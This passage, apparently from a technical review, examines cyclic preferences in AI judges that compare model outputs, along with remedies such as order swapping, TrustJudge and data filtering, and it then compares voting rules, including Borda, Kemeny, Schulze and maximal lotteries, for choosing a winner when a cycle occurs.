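It is surprising that there was only one cycle. Each pair's verdict stayed the same when the outputs were swapped on about 60% of the 805 prompts. If independent errors at a uniform rate had caused all the conflicts between the two orders, the judge would have erred about 28% of the time in each order, and the 217 prompts should have contained about 25 cycles. Either most of the conflicts had another cause, such as position bias, or the errors were concentrated on difficult prompts.

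### What repeated queries would show

A single set of verdicts is not enough to tell whether a judge has cyclic preferences or made a mistake. A researcher would need to ask the judge about each pair many times and compare the answers' win rates. Psychologists and economists use two standards for such rates.

- **Weak stochastic transitivity:** if A beats B at least half the time and B beats C at least half the time, then A beats C at least half the time.
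- **Strong stochastic transitivity:** under the same conditions, A beats C at least as often as A beats B or B beats C, whichever is more frequent.

Suppose A beats B 60% of the time and B beats C 80% of the time. The strong standard requires A to beat C at least 80% of the time. 70% would meet only the weak standard, and 45% would meet neither. The Bradley-Terry model always meets the strong standard, and here it predicts that A beats C 86% of the time.

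Average win rates can meet the weak standard and narrowly miss the strong one. In Xu and colleagues' results, GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-4o each won 50% of their comparisons with each other. If that tie is exact, the strong standard requires both to have the same win rate against any third model, but GPT-4-Turbo beat Claude 3 Opus 72% of the time and GPT-4o beat it 68% of the time.

If a cycle came from a random mistake, repeating the three comparisons should show that at least one of the original verdicts was one the judge usually doesn't give. If the judge instead prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A more than half the time in each case, it violates weak stochastic transitivity. With 100 independent queries per pair, the standard error is at most five percentage points, so a true rate of 60% would be barely distinguishable from an even split.

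Repeating the same prompt may not be enough to show whether a cycle is stable. Xu and colleagues queried the judge twice in each order, but they had set its temperature, which controls how much its output varies, to zero, so it would tend to repeat its mistakes. Rewording the instructions or allowing more randomness would be a better test.

### Criteria that shift from pair to pair

The best-known evidence for repeatable cycles comes from people. In *Intransitivity of Preferences*, Tversky (1969) constructed five gambles. From one to the next, the chance of winning rose in equal steps from 7/24 to 11/24, while the prize fell from $5.00 to $4.00 in 25-cent steps. Participants saw the chance as a shaded part of a wheel, so neighbouring gambles looked almost equally likely to win. Tversky selected eight of 18 students after a preliminary session and offered them each pair 20 times.

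Several of Tversky's participants usually chose the larger prize when two gambles had similar odds, but the better chance of winning when the odds were far apart. Their choices formed a cycle in the direction Tversky had predicted. The proposed explanation was a rule called a lexicographic semiorder. Someone who follows this rule compares options on the most important criterion first, and turns to the next only if the difference is too small to matter. Regenwetter and Guo later put the rule into probabilistic form in *Rationality or Irrationality of Preferences?*.

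A judge could follow the same rule. Suppose it prefers the more accurate answer if the scores differ by more than five points, and otherwise prefers the shorter one:

| Answer | Accuracy | Words |
|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 100 |
| B | 84 | 200 |
| C | 88 | 300 |

The judge prefers A to B and B to C because the preferred answer in each pair is shorter, but it prefers C to A because C is more accurate. Its verdicts would stay the same if the answers were shown in the opposite order or the comparisons were repeated. If the accuracy scores were 20 points apart, accuracy would decide every pair and the cycle would disappear. Switching between criteria can therefore produce more cycles among similar answers, as noise and position bias do.

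Yu and colleagues suggest two possible causes of a judge's cyclic preferences but don't test either. The judge may miss small differences between neighbouring answers that add up over a longer chain, or the answers may have conflicting strengths, as in Condorcet's paradox.

Psychologists still dispute what Tversky's experiment showed. In *Testing for intransitivity of preferences predicted by a lexicographic semi-order* (2007), Birnbaum and Gutierrez noted that the original analysis did not allow for participants having different true orders of preference. In *Transitivity of Preferences* (2011), Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober reconsidered Tversky's data and later studies, and argued that there was still no unambiguous evidence of intransitive preferences.

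People's preferences can vary over time while remaining transitive at every moment. Suppose someone ranks three gambles in the order A, B, C on a third of days, B, C, A on another third, and C, A, B on the rest. Over many days, this person chooses A over B, B over C, and C over A two thirds of the time each. These rates violate weak stochastic transitivity, although the person never holds a cyclic preference.

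Win rates can still rule out such a mixture. In any ranking, at most two of the statements "A beats B", "B beats C" and "C beats A" can be true, so the three rates can total at most 200%, however often the ranking changes. A mixture of transitive rankings could produce three rates of two-thirds, but not three rates of 80%. A total above 200% would be stronger evidence that an AI judge has cyclic preferences than a single cycle that survived swapping.

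Feng and colleagues instead tested the role of shifting criteria by having a judge write one set of criteria for each question, then use it for every pair of answers. Conflicts between the two orders fell by 16.1%. A broader measure, the smallest number of verdicts that would have to change for all of them to fit a ranking, fell by 11.0%. The researchers take this as evidence that judges normally change their criteria from one pair to the next.

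However, the broader measure also counts order conflicts, because a ranking can agree with only one of two conflicting verdicts. On the hard questions, Gemini-2.5-Pro gave conflicting verdicts on an average of 3.75 of the 15 pairs, and its verdicts needed an average of 4.08 changes in total, which leaves only 0.33 changes per question for other contradictions. If conflicts fell by 16.1% but the total fell by only 11.0%, the other contradictions probably didn't fall at all. The fixed criteria clearly made the judge less sensitive to order, but the experiment is not good evidence that they prevented cycles.

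Cycle rates for human raters of AI-written answers are hard to find. The nearest comparison is also from Feng and colleagues, who had 20 graduate students compare answers to 50 questions. Verdicts conflicted between the two orders on 14.5% of the easy pairs and 33.2% of the hard ones, which puts the students between Gemini-2.5-Pro and GPT-5-Chat on the hard version. But different students judged the two orders, so the figures include ordinary disagreement between people and are weak evidence of whether any one person's preferences were cyclic.

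### Changing how the judge is asked

The simplest remedy is to have the judge compare each pair in both orders. In Xu and colleagues' experiments, this reduced GPT-4-Turbo's contradictions by 17% to 44% compared with showing each pair once in a random order. The reduction was smallest when all three models being compared were similar. With single queries in random order, the average win rates of Qwen1.5-72B, Yi-34B and Claude 3 Opus also formed a cycle, which did not appear when results were averaged over both orders.

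GPT-3.5-Turbo did slightly worse when it judged each pair of outputs in both orders than when it judged them in only one. Its position bias was so strong that the order changed at least one verdict on more than 96% of prompts. Averaging the results from the two orders turned many of its preferences into near-ties, which created new contradictions.

Xu and colleagues also tried different instructions for GPT-4-Turbo when it judged the three similar models. Some versions included a checklist of yes-or-no questions about the task, some asked for written reasoning before the verdict, and some allowed ties. The table gives counts out of 805 prompts.

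| Instructions | All three verdicts survive swapping | Contradictions, with near-ties counted as ties | Contradictions, without that rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict only | 217 | 68 | 23 |
| Verdict with checklist | 227 | 64 | 23 |
| Reasoning first | 301 | 153 | 47 |
| Reasoning with checklist | 268 | 177 | 52 |
| Reasoning, ties allowed | 210 | 144 | 92 |
| Reasoning with checklist, ties allowed | 181 | 193 | 139 |

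The checklist made almost no difference when the judge gave only a verdict, and slightly increased contradictions when it reasoned first. Written reasoning made the judge less sensitive to the order of the outputs but more than doubled its contradictions. Without a checklist, allowing ties slightly reduced contradictions under one counting rule and nearly doubled them under the other.

Other evidence on reasoning is mixed. Feng and colleagues found that gpt-oss-120b became somewhat more consistent when they raised its reasoning effort. Wang, Song and colleagues (2025), in *TrustJudge*, found the reverse when they compared Llama-3.1-8B with a version trained to reason. The reasoning version gave contradictory judgments on 64% of sets of five answers, compared with 37% for the original. The paper suggests that training on mathematics may have damaged the model's ability to judge.

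Using several judges helps a little. In Feng and colleagues' study, the verdicts of a panel of three weaker models needed 15% fewer changes to fit a ranking than those of its best member on the easy questions, but only 2% fewer on the hard ones. Having copies of one model debate before judging usually made the verdicts less consistent.

### Keeping the judge's probabilities

TrustJudge targets the ties that appear when a judge's verdict changes with the order of the two outputs. A language model assigns a probability to each possible verdict before it produces one. TrustJudge adds these probabilities across both orders and picks the verdict with the highest total. Suppose a judge gives A a 70% chance of being better in one order and 40% in the other, while B gets 20% and 50%, and a tie gets 10% both times. The usual method counts one win each and records a tie. TrustJudge's totals are 110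 for A, 70 for B and 20 for a tie, so A wins.

Wang and colleagues tested this on answers to 580 questions from two chatbot benchmarks. The table shows the share of five-answer sets in which the judge's verdicts contradicted each other, and how often its verdicts matched the reference verdicts.

| Judge | Contradictions: usual method | Contradictions: TrustJudge | Accuracy: usual method | Accuracy: TrustJudge |
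|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 54.7% | 17.8% | 72.1% | 78.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 37.0% | 8.5% | 75.7% | 81.7% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 15.2% | 4.4% | 80.4% | 81.6% |
| GPT-4o | 24.3% | 6.0% | 78.7% | 81.5% |

These are large reductions, but most of the original contradictions involved ties, and the usual method had created many of those ties by discarding how strongly the judge preferred one output. The accuracy gains also call for caution, because a tie counts as wrong when the reference verdict names a winner, so even breaking ties at random would raise the score. TrustJudge also needs access to the judge's probabilities, or to a related measure of how predictable the text is to the model.

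### Filtering the data

Another approach is to train a judge on more consistent examples. In ELSPR, Yu and colleagues had Qwen2.5-Max compare answers from 14 models. They found groups of answers linked by contradictory preferences and ranked the answers in each group by their number of wins. They then removed every verdict that conflicted with this ranking, about a fifth of the data, and trained the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B on the rest.

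Filtering the training data reduced the share of answers in such groups from 64.3% to 50.5%. Removing a random fifth of the data instead had little effect, so the improvement did not come from using a smaller training set. The judge's agreement with human preferences rose only from 66.5% to 67.1%.

Filtering can also happen after judging. Huang, Sun and Yang (2026), in *Prompt Perturbation for Reliable LLM Evaluation over Comparison Graphs*, had GPT-5.2 write four paraphrases of each of 80 questions. A judge compared 20 models on all five versions, which produced 50 sets of verdicts in each of eight subject areas. The researchers kept the 25 sets with the fewest cycles of three or four models and ranked the models using samples of those sets.

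Each ranking was scored by its distance from the order on a public leaderboard based on human votes, where 0 means identical rankings and 1 means reversed ones. Filtering reduced the average distance from 0.068 to 0.056 with GPT-5 as the judge, and from 0.083 to 0.070 with an open judge from the Prometheus family. It helped in five of the eight areas for each judge. Ranking models by their number of wins, without filtering, gave nearly the same result.

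This method improves the ranking but does not change the judge, so the judge would produce just as many cycles on the next question. It may also discard useful evidence. A question can produce cycles because the judge is unreliable or because the models have different strengths, and counting the cycles does not separate these two causes.

### Consistency and accuracy

A judge's contradictions set a minimum on its errors. If the correct verdicts form a ranking, and at least four of the judge's verdicts must change before they all fit one, then at least four are wrong. Across 13 judges, Feng and colleagues found a strong correlation between inconsistency and error rates on a benchmark with known answers. More capable models tend to be more consistent and make fewer errors.

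But there is no corresponding maximum, since a judge can be wrong without contradicting itself. In Gupta and Kumar's study of summaries, only 4.1% of Mistral-Small-3.1's triples were cyclic when it judged coherence, yet its ranking of eight summarization systems matched the human ranking on just 15 of 28 pairs, about what chance would give. Gupta and Kumar also tried removing cycles by reversing as few verdicts as possible. Compared with ranking the systems by win rate, this brought one judge's ranking closer to the human one, moved another's further away and left two unchanged.

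Models that score answers consistently can also disagree with people. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (Tiwari, 2026), two small models each scored 300 answers three times. Llama-3-8B gave the same score all three times for 97% of answers, and Qwen2.5-7B did so for 92%. But their scores correlated at only 0.28 and 0.34 with the average scores of nine people, who agreed closely with one another.

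Brocai and Becker argue that a better test of a judge is whether it is consistent on pairs that people consider far apart. Across their 12 combinations of judge and text collection, consistency on those pairs correlated at 0.90 with how well the judge reproduced the human ranking. Consistency on all pairs correlated at 0.56, which was not statistically significant in so small a sample. Errors on close pairs have little effect on an overall ranking, but they matter more when a developer must choose among several good answers.

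Even that test would not always catch a judge with a consistent bias. A judge that always prefers the longer answer produces no cycles among answers of different lengths, and its verdicts stay the same when a researcher repeats the question or swaps the order. Asking in both orders, using TrustJudge or filtering out cycles would therefore not correct the bias. Xu and colleagues found that GPT-3.5-Turbo's preferences rarely formed full cycles once they had averaged out the effect of order. They suspect that the remaining preferences may have reflected fixed biases, such as one toward wordy answers.

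## Which candidate should win when preferences form a cycle?

Some cycles remain after every remedy, and a developer who has to return one answer still needs a way to choose it. Voting theorists have worked on this problem since the eighteenth century, when Condorcet and Jean-Charles de Borda disagreed about how to combine votes. They have proposed dozens of rules, each with a sensible reason behind it, but in a cycle these rules can favour different candidates.

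### One set of win rates, three possible winners

Suppose a judge has compared four candidates many times. Each row shows how often that candidate beats the others.

| | Against A | Against B | Against C | Against D | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 0.70 | 0.35 | 0.70 | 1.75 |
| B | 0.30 | – | 0.55 | 0.95 | 1.80 |
| C | 0.65 | 0.45 | – | 0.60 | 1.70 |
| D | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.40 | – | 0.75 |

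A usually beats B, B usually beats C, and C usually beats A, while D usually loses to all three. The best-known rules give these results:

| Rule | What it looks for | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| Borda | Highest total win rate | B |
| Copeland | Most opponents beaten | A, B and C tie |
| Kemeny | Top of the order that contradicts the verdicts least | C |
| Minimax | Mildest worst defeat | C |
| Ranked pairs | Top of an order built from the clearest results | C |
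| Winner stays on | Most time at the table against random challengers | A |
| Top cycle, uncovered set | A shortlist | A, B and C |
| Maximal lottery | A random choice that no candidate usually beats | C 50%, B 37.5%, A 12.5% |

### Adding up wins

Borda and Copeland scores are equal when the judge gives one yes-or-no verdict per pair. Every win rate is then 0 or 1, so the sum of a candidate's win rates (its Borda score) equals the number of opponents it beats (its Copeland score). The two rules can rank candidates differently only when the judge gives graded verdicts or compares each pair more than once, as in the example.

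A Borda score divided by the number of opponents is the chance of beating an opponent drawn at random. That chance is 60% for B, 58% for A and 57% for C. B's lead comes entirely from D, which it beats 95% of the time. Without D, the totals are 1.10 for C, 1.05 for A and 0.85 for B, so the order reverses. D loses to all three and would never be selected, but including it changes which of the others wins. Bradley-Terry ratings fitted to a full round-robin also put B first.

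Copeland's rule ignores margins, so a 95% win counts no more than a 55% win. The reason to use it is that a Copeland winner needs the fewest reversed verdicts to become a Condorcet winner, as Brandt, Brill and Harrenstein point out in *Tournament Solutions*. In the example, A, B and C each need one reversal, so they tie.

Neither rule gives extra credit for beating a strong opponent, but a rule based on a table-tennis game does. The winner of each match stays at the table, a random challenger steps up, and the rule selects the candidate who holds the table most often. Strong candidates are at the table more, so beating them counts for more. Brandt and colleagues describe a version that uses only who beats whom, in which A, B and C would tie. With the win rates in the example, A wins narrowly, holding the table 30.5% of the time, compared with 30.1% for C, 29.4% for B and 10.1% for D. Each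 of the three candidates in the cycle therefore comes first under at least one rule.

Borda can also disagree with most other rules when there is no cycle. Suppose A beats B, C and D 55% of the time each, and B beats C and D 95% of the time each. A is the Condorcet winner, but B wins under Borda because its win rates add up to 2.35 and A's add up to 1.65. Someone could favour A because the judge would usually prefer it to whatever else the developer returned, or B because it is almost even with A and far ahead of C and D, while A barely beats anyone. More data would not settle this disagreement, because it is about what "best" means.

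The Borda winner can differ from the Condorcet winner, but only within limits. According to the voting chapter of *Handbook of Computational Social Choice* (Brandt, Conitzer and colleagues, 2016), a Condorcet winner always has an above-average Borda score, and a candidate that loses to every other never has the highest. Two compromises build on these properties. Black's rule selects the Condorcet winner if there is one and the Borda winner otherwise, so it picks B in the original example. Nanson's rule repeatedly removes every candidate with a below-average Borda score. In the same example, it removes D, then B, and picks C over A.

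### Overruling the weakest verdict

Any ranking of A, B and C contradicts at least one of the judge's majority verdicts. Several rules choose the ranking or winner that contradicts only the weakest verdict, which here is B's 55% win over C.

Kemeny's rule scores a ranking by adding, for every pair, the rate at which the higher-ranked candidate beats the lower-ranked one. The order C, A, B, D scores 4.05 out of 6, compared with 3.85 for A, B, C, D and 3.75 for B, C, A, D. Finding the highest-scoring order is hard in general because the number of possible orders grows rapidly with the number of candidates, but this rarely matters for best-of-n selection. Eight candidates have 40,320 possible orders, and Liu and colleagues needed less than half a second for an exact search over 18 candidates.

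Minimax compares each candidate's worst result, which is 35% for A, 30% for B, 45% for C and 5% for D, and picks C because its worst defeat is the narrowest. Ranked pairs goes through the results from most to least lopsided and accepts each one unless it would complete a cycle. It accepts B over D, A over B, A over D, C over A and C over D, then rejects B over C. The resulting order is C, A, B, D.

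With three candidates, these rules always agree, because each drops the narrowest result in the cycle. With more candidates, they may disagree. Suppose three candidates beat one another in a circle, 80% to 20%, and each beats a fourth 55% to 45%. Minimax picks the fourth, even though it loses to all the others, because its worst result is 45% and theirs is 20%.

Schulze's method, which the Wikimedia Foundation has used for internal elections, avoids this by comparing chains of wins, scoring each chain by its narrowest win. In the original example, the chain from C to B through A scores 65%, while B's direct win over C scores 55%, so C ranks ahead of B. C also ranks ahead of A, 65% to 55%, so it wins.

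All of these methods use the strength of each preference. If the judge gives only one verdict per pair, every defeat is equally bad. Minimax then ties all candidates that have lost at least once, and the result of ranked pairs depends on how it breaks ties. Kemeny's rule still works, but it can only count the verdicts that each order contradicts. Suppose W beats X and Y, X beats Y and Z, Y beats Z, and Z beats W. The order W, X, Y, Z contradicts only the last verdict, and every other order contradicts more, so W wins. Copeland's rule would tie W and X, with two wins each.

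### Making a shortlist

A more cautious approach is to identify the group of candidates with a reasonable claim to win, such as the top cycle, which is the smallest group whose members all beat everyone outside it. In the original example, the top cycle contains A, B and C.

The top cycle can be too generous. Suppose three criteria rank W, X, Y and Z as follows, and the majority decides each pair:

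| Criterion | Ranking |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | W, X, Y, Z |
| Clarity | X, Y, Z, W |
| Brevity | Z, W, X, Y |

The majority verdicts are the same as in the last example, and all four candidates are in the top cycle. But Y is worse than X on every criterion. It is in the top cycle only because it beats Z, which beats W, which beats X.

The uncovered set consists of the candidates that no other candidate covers. One candidate covers another if it beats that candidate and everyone that candidate beats. X covers Y because it beats both Y and Z, the only candidate that Y beats. That leaves W, X and Z in the uncovered set. For every other candidate, each of these three either beats that candidate or beats someone who does. Brandt and colleagues report that a rule relying only on who beats whom must choose from the uncovered set to guarantee that it never selects a candidate that every voter ranks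 below the same alternative.

A shortlist does not determine which answer to return. In the original example, the uncovered set is also A, B and C, so it excludes only D.

### Choosing by lottery

Whichever of A, B and C the developer selects, the judge prefers another candidate at least 55% of the time. Choosing at random can avoid this, just as a rock-paper-scissors player who chooses at random is harder to beat than one who always chooses rock.

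A maximal lottery assigns probabilities to the candidates so that no candidate beats one drawn at random with those probabilities more than half the time. With three candidates in a cycle, each one's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two. A beats B by 40 percentage points, C beats A by 30, and B beats C by 10, so C gets 50%, B gets 37.5% and A gets 12.5%. Against a candidate drawn this way, A, B and C each win half the time and D wins 26% of the time. A computer can find the probabilities quickly for any number of candidates by solving a set of linear constraints.

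The probabilities do not measure quality. Suppose C improves and beats A 75% of the time instead of 65%. C's probability falls from 50% to 40%, while B's rises from 37.5% to 50%. A is now a weaker choice, so the lottery draws it less often relative to B, which beats C. A developer who always returned the most probable candidate would switch from C to B because C had improved.

Nash averaging, a method for rating machine-learning systems, uses almost the same lottery. It replaces margins with log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of a candidate's chance of winning to its chance of losing. The lottery then picks C 51% of the time, B 37% and A 12%. Nash averaging rates each candidate by its average log-odds against opponents drawn from this lottery. A, B and C tie for first place with a score of 0, and D scores −1.4.

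A lottery is better suited to a system that answers many users than to one that must justify a single decision. If a judge ranks people by how urgently they need housing, for example, drawing a name at random would be hard to defend.

### What the axioms rule out

Theorists compare rules by listing conditions, or axioms, that a good rule should meet. Four are especially relevant to AI judges:

- **Condorcet consistency:** a candidate that beats every other always wins.
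- **Independence of irrelevant alternatives:** the order of two candidates depends only on how those two compare with each other.
- **Independence of clones:** adding near-copies of a candidate does not help or hurt the others.
- **Monotonicity:** a candidate never loses its win because it did better.

| Rule | Condorcet consistency | Independence of clones | Monotonicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Borda | No | No | Yes |
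| Copeland | Yes | No | Yes |
| Kemeny | Yes | No | Yes |
| Minimax | Yes | No | Yes |
| Ranked pairs, Schulze | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Top cycle, uncovered set | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Maximal lottery | Yes | Yes | No, for its probabilities |

None of these rules satisfies independence of irrelevant alternatives, so the table has no column for it. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that with three or more candidates, no method of turning every possible set of voters' rankings into a collective ranking can meet this condition, respect unanimous preferences and avoid making one voter a dictator. The example illustrates the difficulty, because a ranking that followed every direct comparison would have to put A above B, B above C and C above A, which is impossible.

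Under every Condorcet-consistent rule that names a single winner, removing a losing candidate can change the winner. If C wins and A drops out, B must win because it beats both remaining candidates. If A wins, removing B makes C the winner, and if B wins, removing C makes A the winner. Some rules limit this influence. Kemeny, ranked pairs and the maximal lottery give the same result with or without D, but Borda's result changes when D is removed.

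Monotonicity sounds easy to satisfy, yet methods that eliminate candidates in rounds often violate it. The handbook by Brandt and colleagues gives an example with 17 voters and three candidates, here X, Y and Z, in which the candidate with the fewest first places drops out:

| Voters | Original ranking | Changed ranking |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | X, Y, Z | Same |
| 4 | Y, Z, X | Same |
| 5 | Z, X, Y | Same |
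| 2 | Y, X, Z | X, Y, Z |

With the original rankings, Z drops out and X beats Y, 11 to 6. X loses if two voters move it up to first place, because Y then drops out instead and Z beats X, 9 to 8.

### The case for counting wins

Borda fails two of the tests in the table, but it has strong axiomatic support. Rubinstein showed in 1980 that when every pair has one verdict, ranking candidates by their number of wins is the only method that treats candidates alike, rewards additional wins, and ignores matches between other candidates when ordering any two.

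The last condition is debatable. It means that A's position relative to B cannot depend on whether C beats D, even though that result may show which of A's and B's wins came against strong opponents. The winner-stays-on method drops the condition for this reason.

Young had characterised Borda's rule in 1974 for voters who rank the candidates. Nitzan and Rubinstein (1981), in *A further characterization of Borda ranking method*, extended the idea to voters whose own preferences may contain cycles, which makes their result a better fit for AI judges. They imagine a tournament with several rounds, in each of which every pair meets once. Adding up wins across rounds is the only ranking method with these properties:

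- **Neutrality:** the candidates' names do not matter.
- **Monotonicity:** if A ranks above B and then gains a win over some third candidate, A stays above B.
- **Consistency:** if two sets of rounds both rank A above B, so does the combined set.
- **Cancellation:** if every pair has split its matches evenly, all candidates tie.

An important step in the proof shows that the ranking can depend only on the margins. Suppose two sets of rounds have the same margin for every pair but rank A and B differently. Reversing every verdict in the second set reverses its ranking, so both sets now rank A and B the same way. Consistency requires the combined set to rank them that way too. But the combined margins are all zero, so cancellation requires a tie, which is a contradiction.

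Consistency is where Borda and Condorcet part ways. The handbook by Brandt and colleagues shows that no Condorcet-consistent way of selecting winners can satisfy it. Suppose a judge ranks the outputs of models X, Y and Z on two batches of prompts:

| Batch | Prompts | Ranking |
|---|---|---|
| First | 2 | X, Y, Z |
| First | 2 | Z, X, Y |
| First | 2 | Y, Z, X |
| Second | 2 | Y, X, Z |
| Second | 1 | X, Y, Z |

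The first batch is a balanced cycle, so any neutral rule ties the three models. In the second batch, Y beats both others. When the batches are combined, X beats both Y and Z by five prompts to four, so a Condorcet-consistent rule must choose X. Borda instead chooses Y, with 11 pairwise wins to X's 10. Y seems the natural winner, since the first batch was a tie and Y won the second.

This is an argument for using Borda on a leaderboard that keeps adding prompts, because a model that leads on both the old prompts and the new ones will also lead overall. Kemeny's rule offers part of this benefit, because it satisfies a weaker form of consistency that applies to whole rankings. If two batches of prompts produce the same best ranking, the combined batch does too. In 1978 Young and Levenglick proved that Kemeny's rule is the only neutral, Condorcet-consistent ranking rule with this property.

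### Near-duplicate answers

Clones matter in best-of-n selection because a model that answers the same prompt many times often repeats itself. Suppose one candidate in the original example has an exact copy, which ties with it and gets the same results against every other candidate.

| Rule | No copies | Second copy of A | Second copy of B | Second copy of C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Borda | B | C | A | B |
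| Copeland, with ties worth half a win | A, B and C tie | C | A | B |
| Kemeny | C | C | C | C |
| Minimax, ranked pairs, Schulze | C | C | C | C |

Under Copeland's rule, copying a candidate helps whichever one beats it. C beats A, so a second copy of A gives C another win. Borda tends to do the same, and a single copy of B is enough to put A ahead of B. The winner therefore depends on how often the model repeated itself, even though the quality of the answers hasn't changed.

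Under Kemeny's rule, adding one copy of a candidate doesn't change the winner, but adding several can. With four copies of B in total, the penalty for contradicting B's narrow win over C is four times as large as before. Contradicting C's win over A now carries a smaller penalty, so A moves to the top. With five copies of C, B wins.

Minimax is safe from exact copies, since a tie is never a candidate's worst defeat. It can fail when similar answers form a cycle among themselves. For example, C could be replaced by three versions that have the same results as C against the other candidates, but the first beats the second 75% of the time, the second beats the third 75% of the time, and the third beats the first 75% of the time. Each version's worst result is then 25%, so minimax switches to A, whose worst result is 35%. Ranked pairs and Schulze's method still choose a version of C.

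The top cycle and uncovered set may include several copies of one answer, but copying an answer does not remove any other candidate from either set. If one version beats its near-copy and their other results are the same, it covers the copy, and the uncovered set keeps only the better version. In a maximal lottery, copies share the original's probability, so three copies of C together have a 50% chance of winning.

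Developers can also remove duplicates before judging, for instance by keeping one solution for each final answer to a mathematics problem. Duplicates are easy to identify when answers match exactly, but with essays or advice, someone must decide how similar two responses must be to count as duplicates.

### Preference or noise

The axioms don't determine whether a cycle reflects the judge's real preferences or errors in its judgments. If it comes from errors, a rule should recover the underlying order. If the judge really prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, no such order exists, and the rule has to choose a winner despite the conflict.

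Condorcet took the first view. He assumed that a true ranking exists and that each verdict is independently right with the same probability p, which is above one half. If one ranking agrees with one more verdict than another, it makes the observed results p/(1 − p) times as likely. The most likely ranking is therefore the one that agrees with the most verdicts, which is Kemeny's. Young made this argument precise in the 1980s, two centuries after Condorcet proposed the model.

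Young also found that the most likely ranking need not begin with the candidate most likely to be best. A candidate's probability of being best is the sum of the probabilities of all the rankings that put it first. When p is close to one half, no ranking is much more likely than the others, and the sum is largest for the candidate with the most wins, the Borda winner. When p is close to 1, the best-fitting rankings account for nearly all the probability, so Kemeny's winner is the most likely to be best.

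But judges make more mistakes on close pairs, so a single error rate does not describe them well. If the win rates show how reliable each verdict is, we can find the most likely ranking by weighting each pair by its log-odds, as Liu and colleagues do. A 95% result then counts about 15 times as much as a 55% result. In the example, the weights are 0.85 for A over B, 0.62 for C over A and 0.20 for B over C. B over C still has the lowest weight, so it is the verdict to overrule, and C still wins.

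Another version of the noise view supports Borda. Suppose every candidate has a quality score, the true margin between two candidates is the difference between their scores, and errors are equally large for every pair. The scores that best fit the observed margins then put the candidates in Borda order. Any table of margins can be split into a part that follows from such scores and a part made up only of cycles, and Borda discards the cyclic part.

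Fitting scores can discard a lot of information about the judge's preferences. In the example, the scores predict that B beats A 51% of the time, but B wins only 30% of the time. That gap could be chance if the judge made a handful of comparisons, but if it made several hundred, the scores describe its preferences poorly.

Repeated queries therefore help to choose the rule as well as to diagnose the judge. If the 55% rate for B over C comes from 100 queries, it is only one standard error above an even split. B may lose to C slightly more often than it wins, in which case there is no cycle and C is the Condorcet winner. A much larger sample could confirm that the average rates form a cycle, but it would not prove that the judge holds a cyclic preference at any one time. The three rates add up to only 190%, and a judge that switches between transitive rankings can produce a total of up to 200%.

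Liu and colleagues simulated 5,120 sets of 14 candidates, nearly all with cycles in their true win rates. They measured how far each rule's ranking fell short of the ranking that best fits those rates, with a score of 0 meaning that it fits equally well.

| Method | 4 comparisons per pair | 16 comparisons per pair | 64 comparisons per pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Borda | 20.8 | 17.5 | 15.1 |
| Copeland | 21.0 | 18.5 | 16.5 |
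| Kemeny, weighted by log-odds | 14.0 | 5.8 | 1.9 |
| CloseSort | 11.5 | 3.0 | 0.7 |

Borda and Copeland improve only slowly with more data, because much of their shortfall comes from the rules themselves, not from sampling error. CloseSort, Liu and colleagues' own method, first fits a simplified model that gives each candidate two numbers instead of one, which allows for cycles. Fitting this model removes some of the noise, and CloseSort beats Kemeny's rule even though Kemeny's rule fits the observed results exactly. But the simulated data came from the same kind of model that CloseSort fits, so its advantage is likely to be smaller on other data. The score also measures what Kemeny's rule is designed to optimise, so a good score is not evidence that this is the right goal.

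The gaps were smaller on real judges' scores. Nobody knew the true order, so the target was the ranking that best fit the observed votes. Among the 1,249 sets of pooled votes that contained a cycle, the average shortfall from that ranking was 0.055 for CloseSort, 0.071 for Copeland, 0.088 for Bradley-Terry, 0.097 for Schulze and 0.099 for Borda. These figures are on a different scale from those in the simulations.

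The choice of rule then depends on what the developer believes about the cycle and needs from the result:

| What explains the cycle | What the developer needs | Suitable rule |
|---|---|---|
| Errors around a true order | A ranking | Kemeny |
| Errors around a scale of quality | A ranking or a winner | Borda |
| Real preferences | One fixed winner | Ranked pairs or Schulze |
| Real preferences | A choice that no candidate usually beats | Maximal lottery |
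| Unclear, or differences too small to matter | A ranking that allows ties | Top cycle, then the same rule for the rest |

Accepting a real cycle makes most sense when the judge's verdicts represent people's preferences. If majorities of users would prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, a maximal lottery treats their preferences even-handedly. But if the cycle arises only because the judge compares one pair on accuracy and another on brevity, the developer would do better to decide how much each criterion matters and run the judge again.

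### Declaring a tie

A ranking can include ties. *BLITZRANK* (Agrawal, Nguyen and Kiela, 2026) treats a cycle as a sign that the judge cannot separate the candidates in it, and gives them the same rank. In the example, A, B and C share first place and D comes last.

BlitzRank is a method for ordering search results. A judge ranks 10 or 20 documents at a time, and the program combines these partial rankings into one network of preferences. If A beats B and B beats C, the program places A above C without a direct comparison. If the preferences also lead back from C to A, it puts all three in one tier. The program stops when it has settled how each of the top ten documents relates to every other.

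Agrawal and colleagues tested this on 14 collections of documents, starting each search with 100 results. With GPT-4.1 and Gemini-3-Flash as judges, BlitzRank scored 56.9 on a standard 100-point measure of ranking quality when it compared ten documents at a time. A pairwise comparison method scored 57.0 but used almost eight times as much text. Allowing ties did not noticeably harm the rankings, although the test cannot separate the effect of ties from the effect of comparing ten documents at once.

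Cycles were fairly rare. On one collection, with GPT-4.1 as the judge, the 100 documents fell into an average of 94 tiers when the judge read 10 at a time and 85 when it read 20. The researchers suggest that the judge paid less attention to documents in the middle of a longer list.

Agrawal and colleagues also checked whether tied documents were alike by scoring how well each document's words matched the search. Scores varied about 40% less among tied documents than in equally large groups of neighbouring documents that were not tied. They conclude that the cycles reflect real similarity rather than noise. But a judge that makes random errors also makes most of them on similar documents, so both explanations predict this result. The result still supports treating tied documents as roughly equal, whatever caused the cycle.

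The main risk is that one wrong verdict can turn a whole ranking into a single tie, as in the groups that Yu and colleagues counted. Agrawal and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes the judge makes no random errors, but their results suggest that such ties are rare with capable models. Before accepting a large tie, a developer could reduce the risk by rerunning the comparisons that keep the candidates tied.

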